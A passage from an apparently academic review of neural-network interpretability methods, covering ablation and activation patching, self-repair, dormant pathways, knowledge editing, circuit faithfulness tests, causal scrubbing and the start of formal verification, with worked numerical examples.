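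Yan and colleagues also offer a way to report several candidate descriptions instead of one. They draw 100 new datasets of the same size from the probing dataset, allowing inputs to repeat, and find the best description for each. They then keep the descriptions that come out best most often, adding them in order until they account for at least 95 of the 100 datasets. This resampling technique, called the bootstrap, shows how much the best description depends on particular inputs.

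For ResNet-50, a network for photographs, the most frequent description from Network Dissection ranked first in 79.2% of the draws on average. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, the figure was only 27.8%, and it took an average of seven descriptions to cover 90% of the draws. Reporting only the top description for ConvNeXt would therefore hide a lot of uncertainty.

A theorem in the paper gives a lower limit on the probability that the set of candidates contains the right description. The theorem assumes that the right description is on the original list and that its true score is higher than any other description's by at least a fixed margin. Nobody knows the true scores for a real neuron, so the margin is also unknown.

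More seriously, the proof treats the 100 draws as independent trials, even though they all come from the same probing dataset. If that dataset is unrepresentative, most of the draws will be unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose 5% of possible probing datasets favour the wrong description. Most of the 100 draws from one of those datasets will produce the wrong description, and more draws won't help. The set of candidates is still a useful measure of stability, but the proof gives only weak support for the stated probability that the set contains the right description.

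## Removing or replacing a component's output

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without showing that the network uses them. Suppose the imaginary "zebra neuron" is part of a network that labels animals, and every weight leading out of it is zero. It would still respond to sharp stripes, and descriptions of it would score as well as before, but no label would depend on it. In real networks the weights are rarely zero, but another neuron may carry the same information, or a later one may cancel its effect. To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers change the component's output while the network runs and measure what happens to the answer.

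### Zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching

The experimenter first runs the network on an input $x$ and records an output $y$, such as the score for one label. She then runs it again on the same input, but overwrites the activation of component $A$ with a chosen value $\tilde a$ and lets all the later layers compute from that. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the effect as a difference in output:

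$$\text{effect} = y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde a)\big) - y(x)$$

The methods differ in the replacement value:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset.
- Activation patching uses the component's activation on another input. If that input is a random, unrelated one, researchers often call this resample ablation.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example of patching. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation inserted. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

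The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Suppose a network's score for "zebra" is $2a - 15$, where $a$ is one neuron's activation, and the network applies that label whenever the score is positive. On photographs, $a$ is always between 7 and 9 and averages 8. It is 9 on one zebra photograph and 7 on one horse photograph.

| Change made on the zebra photograph | $a$ | Score | Effect | Label |
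|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | | zebra |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −15 | −18 | not zebra |
| Mean ablation | 8 | 1 | −2 | zebra |
| Patching from the horse | 7 | −1 | −4 | not zebra |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look vital, and mean ablation makes it look fairly unimportant. Both results are correct, but the two methods remove different things. Most of the neuron's output is a constant that offsets the −15. Zero ablation removes this constant along with the information about the animal, while mean ablation removes only the information. Patching shows that the difference in this neuron's output between these two photographs is enough to change the label.

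Each row supports a causal claim, such as "on this photograph, replacing 9 with 7 changes the label". The claim is about as secure as an empirical claim can be for that input and that replacement, because the experimenter changed one thing and the network would give the same result again. Extending the claim to other photographs requires testing a random sample of them, and extending it to other replacement values requires trying those values.

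### Deleting selective neurons

By 2018, researchers had published many examples of neurons that responded mainly to one kind of thing, such as cat faces. It was natural to assume that networks depended on these neurons more than on others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They measured how selective each neuron or filter was for one class of image:

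$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on aeroplanes and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

They then set each neuron or filter to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a network that reads digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting selective filters tended to do less damage, though the early layers accounted for most of this effect. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective filters did no more damage than deleting others.

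Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage on CIFAR-10. This is the reverse of the zebra example, but it isn't surprising. If a neuron's activation is 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean activation is 1. Zero ablation changes nothing on the nine pictures, while mean ablation sets the activation to 1, a value it never has on any of the ten.

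Their ablations were much better at predicting how accurate a whole network would be on new images. They plotted accuracy as they deleted more and more filters. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, the area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. This improves understanding of whole networks, but it doesn't require anyone to know what a single filter does.

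Leavitt and Morcos discuss the limits of the result about selective neurons in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). If two neurons carry the same information, deleting either one may do no harm, while deleting both does a lot. Amjad and colleagues also found no benefit from selectivity when they deleted neurons one at a time, but some benefit when they deleted many together. Ukita found that deleting neurons selective for the orientation of lines did more damage than deleting less selective ones, so the kind of selectivity matters too.

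Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective neurons to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks did about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. So the 2018 result is best read as applying to networks that have finished training.

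### Hypotheses that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that research on single neurons relied too much on intuition, because a striking picture or a memorable name makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it reflects the network. They give the example of a neuron that responds most strongly to images of random noise, even though a program that generates its "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square. A neuron with a clear meaning also need not have a clear function, though people tended to assume it did. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

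As a remedy, they proposed stating hypotheses that could be proven false. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague for that. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would show very little. A better hypothesis predicts that deleting selective neurons will lower accuracy. Their strongest example predicts that deleting a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If so, deleting such a direction should do more damage than deleting any one neuron.

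Later work has only partly met this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that causal studies of networks come closer to it, with hypotheses that "range from weakly to moderately falsifiable". It also says that a claim good enough for debugging would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. Effects have been hard to predict, partly because of the values researchers insert and partly because of how later components respond.

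### Replacement values that never occur

In the zebra example, no photograph gives the neuron an activation of 0. Training never adjusted the later layers to handle that value, so we may learn little from their response about how they normally work. Grant and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. Some published patching experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

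Patching in a value from a real input is safer, but it can still create an unnatural activation. The horse's value of 7 is natural for the neuron, but there may be no photograph that produces both that value and the zebra's values for all the other neurons. An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it switches on a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

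*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as two doses of the same change. This view is useful for reading the table above, where the effect grows steadily as the replacement moves away from 9. An experimenter who tries several values can report how the effect changes with the replacement value, instead of a single number that depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Self-repair

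McGrath and colleagues studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts, such as which sport a player plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance to the token the model predicts. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to that token's score (its logit), with every other layer's output unchanged. The total effect is the change in the score when they replace the layer's output and recompute all the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing one layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

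"The Hydra Effect" reports that when one attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A small effect from removing or replacing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant in the intact network.

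Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes raised the score. No simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fitted the data.

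Some of this repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Just before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the sum of all the components' outputs by a number $S$ proportional to the sum's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S'$ is the new divisor and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

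$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. On the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the scale changed in this direction 90.66% of the time with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

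Another explanation is that later components were already canceling part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score, and a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. The score is 3, and removing the first component lowers it to 0. Suppose instead that the later component does nothing unless the first is missing, in which case it adds 7. Removing the first component then lowers the score from 10 to 7. In both cases the direct effect is 10 and removal lowers the score by 3, but only the second network has a backup.

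*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for the first explanation in a much-studied task, where GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". All seven attention heads whose behaviour fitted the paper's formula were opposing other heads in the intact model. This undermines the idea that the network responds to damage by repairing itself, though the finding that single ablations understate importance still stands.

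*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how to find such heads on the same task. Earlier research had identified three main heads that copy the correct name and eight backup heads. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone places a random backup above a random other head only 60% of the time. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance grows, raises this to 94%. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair increased for one head as the model received further training on this task.

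### Dormant pathways

Researchers often want to patch a single direction in a layer's activations, because one direction may represent one property. If $h_B$ is the layer's list of activations on the current input, $h_A$ is the list on the other input, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched list is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues used a network that copies its input to show how this can go wrong. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

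The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ leaves out the third activation. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in this direction from $x = 5$, the hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5. The difference in the first activation, which normally has no effect on the output, caused the patch to change the second activation, which is normally zero.

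A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer. In one block of neurons, DAS found a direction that seemed to carry the order in which the names appeared. Patching it closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the two names, although patching the entire block moved the gap by 8% in the opposite direction. After the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output was removed, patching closed only 13.5% of the gap. For a direction in the sum of all the components' outputs up to that layer, the figure was 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it.

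Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They argue that the test also rejects $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction through which the copying network actually copies its input. This direction is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

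But this result depends on leaving the second part at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the direction passes the test. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes it.) The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because what remains of it lies along the same line. So the example shows that bad directions can pass the test, but it doesn't show that good ones fail.

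Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as closing about half the gap. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a consistent partial effect is still significant. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for other facts.

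In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they would know which interventions used them. They tested DAS, which trains a direction to change the model's answer. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on the planted pathways when those pathways produced unusual activations in individual neurons. Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on such activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, for a version of DAS that wasn't allowed to use the genuine direction. The low figures aren't conclusive, because the check doesn't reliably detect pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range. But DAS can clearly exploit a dormant pathway if one is available.

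Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of patching part of a layer's state with the effect of patching all of it. They prove that if a researcher splits the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. By this calculation, the rest of the block in GPT-2 small contributed about −55%. In their own experiments, patching the part that DAS found often had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match a target effect instead of rewarding the largest one. A researcher who reports a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state.

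### Locating a fact and editing it

If an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

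$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activations restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They also used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one block of neurons, to make the model give a false answer for each fact, and repeated the edits at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where people normally use ROME, edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects.

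This result is less striking than it sounds, because ROME worked so well at almost every layer that there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and editing evidently test different things. Tracing shows which activations are enough to restore an answer after a particular kind of damage, while an edit can override information that the model stores elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. They show that an edit like ROME's can work by creating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't hold the fact.

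Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Even the 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, whereas they asked whether tracing a particular fact helps predict where to edit that fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons leads to better edits than choosing layers by causal tracing. The editing methods it compares also differ in other ways, but a more precise way of locating facts might still be a better guide to editing them.

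## Whether tested components explain the network when put together

To explain how a model recalls a fact or chooses a name, researchers need to know how several components work together. They call such a group a circuit, which usually includes the connections between the components. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that these parts produce the behaviour and that the rest of the network contributes little to it.

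In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does the task with two names, where a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the right completion is "Mary". They worked backwards from the output. They first replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and picked out the heads whose replacement changed the answer most. Then they looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

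The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others make later heads attend less to "John", and three main heads copy the remaining name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself, with mean ablation of the heads outside it. Let $F(C)$ be the average score for the correct name minus the score for the other name when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and let $M$ be the whole model. They set three requirements:

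- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: the two still perform alike after an experimenter removes the same components $K$ from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit.
- Minimality: every component matters in some situation, so for each one there is a set $K$ whose removal makes that component important to the circuit's score.

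The second requirement exists because of backup components. Suppose a network scores 10 if component $A$ or component $B$ works, and 0 if neither does. A third component, $D$, has no effect. Removing $A$ or $B$ alone leaves the score at 10, but removing both lowers it to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | yes | no: without $A$, the circuit scores 0 and the network 10 | yes |
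| $A$ and $B$ | yes | yes | yes: each matters once the other is gone |
| $A$, $B$ and $D$ | yes | yes | no: $D$ never matters |

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main copying heads at once, the score fell by only 5%.

The model's average score was 3.56, and the circuit's was 3.10, or 87% of the model's. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct answer, scored within 0.1 of the model. Judged only by faithfulness, meaning how closely its score matches the model's, the smaller circuit looks better than the fuller one even though it is missing known parts.

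There were too many possible sets $K$ to test them all. Removing random sets, or whole groups of similar heads, affected the circuit and the model in much the same way. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the two differ more, they found some with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. They acknowledge that the circuit is therefore incomplete.

The explanation still led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages that mentioned John and Mary together, mentioned Mary again in a separate sentence, and stopped just before naming the person John gave a bottle of milk to. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence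 mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This is evidence of some understanding, though they concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can be faithful even if its discoverers are wrong about what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the circuit and the explanation of its parts together. In its main example, a network receives three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and should answer "yes" if $x$ or $y$ is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component $A$ checks whether $x > 3$, component $B$ checks whether $y > 3$, a later component combines the two results, and component $C$ is irrelevant.

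1. The researcher works out which activations the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. $A$'s activations on (8, 0, 4) and (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable, because $x$ is greater than 3 in both. $C$'s activations should be interchangeable for any two inputs.
2. She runs the network on (8, 0, 4), but takes $A$'s activation from (5, 6, 7), $B$'s from a random input where $y$ is also at most 3, and $C$'s from any random input. She then does the same one level down. Since $A$ is supposed to ignore $y$ and $z$, she can compute its activation from the $x$ of one input and the $y$ and $z$ of another.
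3. She repeats this for many random choices and measures how much worse the network performs.

Suppose $A$ really checks whether $x > 6$. Its result is "yes" for 8 and "no" for 5, so the swap in step 2 makes the network wrongly answer "no". The drop in performance shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

Redwood Research measures performance by the loss $L$, the error that training reduces. The score compares the loss after the swaps with the model's normal loss and with a baseline, in which the part under study gets unrelated inputs:

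$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, applies this to a small two-layer language model. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before and the text now reads "Durs", they help the model predict "ley". In the usual account, an earlier head records which token came before each token, and the induction head then finds a position where the preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

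The researchers tested what the induction head searches for, what it compares this with, and what it copies. Tested separately, these three parts of the account recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of performance. Together they recovered 35%. If the three losses had added up, only 20% would have remained, so the errors must partly overlap, and nobody could have calculated the joint result from the separate ones. Weyuker's axioms for testing ordinary software similarly imply that testing each part adequately does not guarantee that the whole has been tested adequately.

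The researchers then allowed for more sources of information, such as the last three tokens instead of one. Their revised account recovered 86%. They hadn't been very surprised by the 35%, and neither had some of the researchers who first described induction heads.

When Variengien, one of its discoverers, tested the circuit for the two names with causal scrubbing, it recovered 50% of the original score, compared with 87% in the paper. A version that also restricted some paths through the blocks of neurons recovered 22%. The results varied greatly between sentences. Variengien suspected that replacing activations with those from random other names does more damage than replacing them with averages, and pointed out that causal scrubbing also restricts the paths between heads, which the paper's test did not. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the 87% had suggested,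 but didn't think the result was low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

It is hard to say what counts as a good score. In another experiment, Redwood Research studied a model that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The full hypothesis recovered 72% of performance, but the loss was 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance would have had a loss of only 0.57. The loss was high partly because the model is normally very confident, so the swaps made it confidently wrong.

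A high score can also hide a mistake. An early hypothesis about the same model held that two heads check only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. It recovered 88%, but the heads also respond to whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and adding this raised the figure to 93%. One of the method's creators later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and came to favour judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task.

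### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they replaced components or single connections, what values they inserted, and whether they did so at every token or only some.

Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the two-name circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of an average, and when activations were replaced at every token. The original claim specified both connections and tokens, and the method that best matched it gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage over the other name than the full model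 did. The circuit's discoverers might have chosen different components if they had used a different method.

The circuit's score as a percentage of the model's even depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging the scores first gives 2 divided by 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. On the real circuit, some sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands, and the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a serious weakness if someone wants to predict what the model will do on a new sentence.

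Two methods can disagree about which components matter because they test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its designers compiled it from a known program, so they already knew how it works. One connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but activation patching replaces it with an identical copy from another input, so the connection can be left out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether finding the position is part of the task.

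For the same reason, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studying how GPT-2 small produces a name at all, and mean ablation for studying how it produces one of the two names rather than the other.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into three strict statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added. A connection fails if removing it has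 no more effect than removing most of the random ones.

The tests covered two circuits in hard-coded transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. Two of those four were the circuits for induction and for the task with two names. Of the others, one predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions, and one completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

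| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Two names | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scored very slightly below the model would fail, and a very inaccurate one could pass if it scored too high as often as too low. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it can count a backup connection as unnecessary even though the circuit is incomplete without it. This could be one reason the two-name circuit failed. But passing the first two tests means only that the data showed no clear difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure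 how often the tests miss a real one.

Shi and colleagues also found that the two-name and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's connections, so the circuits did include connections that matter. But the team could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the two-name circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

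Researchers have since created shared benchmarks for circuit-finding methods, and some now look for circuits that come with mathematical proofs, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says the tests by Shi and colleagues come closest so far to the practice it recommends.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

These tests assess a circuit that somebody has already proposed, and a quite different circuit might do just as well on them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks on simple logic functions. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation, and in every case several explanations fitted equally well.

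An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
p &= \max(0,\, a-b) & q &= \max(0,\, b-a)\\
r &= \max(0,\, a+b) & s &= \max(0,\, a+b-1)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "yes" if $p + q + r - 2s$ is greater than 0.5.

| $a$ | $b$ | $p + q$ | $r - 2s$ | Whole network | Answer |
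|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If we set $r$ and $s$ to zero, $p$ and $q$ still give all the right answers, and vice versa. Neither pair works if we remove one of its neurons. One researcher could therefore report that the network checks whether either input is greater than the other, and another that it checks for at least one 1 and then rules out two 1s. Both circuits would be perfectly faithful and have no superfluous parts.

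Requiring completeness would settle this disagreement, because a complete circuit must include all four neurons, but it wouldn't settle what each neuron means. We could describe $p$ as "$a$ is on and $b$ is off" or as "the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$", and the two descriptions agree on all four inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found this kind of ambiguity, with a single circuit having several possible interpretations and a single algorithm matching different parts of a network's activations.

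The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating explanations as simplified models that help people predict and control a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest choosing between explanations partly by how simple they are and whether they help with other tasks.

This is a good reply as long as the rival explanations agree about whatever someone wants to predict. Both researchers could predict the invented network's answer to every input, but the one who knew only about $p$ and $q$ would wrongly expect the network to fail without them. Someone who planned to disable a harmful behaviour by removing its circuit would need to know about any other circuit that could produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for cases like this, where several mechanisms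 are each enough to produce the behaviour.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Checking every possible circuit is feasible only in tiny networks. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Even checking a finished circuit for completeness can take too much computation, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and an experimenter would have to test each one on many sentences.

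*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that there are limits to how much of this work a cleverer method could avoid. It defines many versions of the problem for simple feedforward networks, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Many versions are intractable, which means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. For some, even finding an approximate answer is intractable. The paper also identifies more modest questions that an algorithm can answer efficiently.

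These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to analyze than the hardest networks anyone could construct, and search methods often find useful circuits. But researchers using these methods usually can't tell whether they have missed a smaller or more complete circuit.

### Circuits in larger language models

In larger models, the components that perform a task may not form a neat circuit. *Failure by Interference* examines why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Many attention heads and neurons make separate predictions. Some are right on a wide range of inputs, while others often promote the wrong token. The model makes a mistake when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Increasing the contribution of the reliable components substantially improved performance, so identifying them was useful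 even without a complete circuit.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also starts without a hypothesis about how the model works. Its method learns how far to turn each attention head up or down for a task, then classifies the heads as helpful, interfering or irrelevant. This makes it easier to study many tasks, but the three categories explain much less about how the model reaches an answer than the original two-name circuit did.

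Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the most detailed accounts of a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now old. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons using sparse features, then traced which features influenced one another on a particular prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", as expected if the model first worked out the state.

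Each of these accounts covers one prompt, and the researchers found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they said they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

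## What formal verification proves about a network

A circuit can match a network's answers on thousands of sentences and fail on the next one. Formal verification avoids this problem by covering a whole set of inputs at once. The user gives a program, called a verifier, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of forbidden outputs. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task, the verifier then tries to prove for a network $\Phi$ that

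$$\Phi(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For example, $X$ might contain every picture that differs from a photograph of a cow by at most one step in each brightness value, and $S$ might contain every output in which "cow" isn't the top label. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so there are up to $3^{3072}$ such pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

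A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample (an input in $X$ that leads to a forbidden output), or stop without a result. It is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports this for every property that holds.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Huang and colleagues print the weights of the small network from Sun and colleagues' paper but don't calculate ranges for it. A reader can calculate them by hand from those weights.

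Suppose the two inputs, $a$ and $b$, can each be anything from 0 to 0.1. The ranges in the first hidden layer are:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Range of the sum | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ | $4a + b$ | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| $n_{2,2}$ | $-2b$ | [−0.2, 0] | 0 |
| $n_{2,3}$ | $-a + b$ | [−0.1, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |

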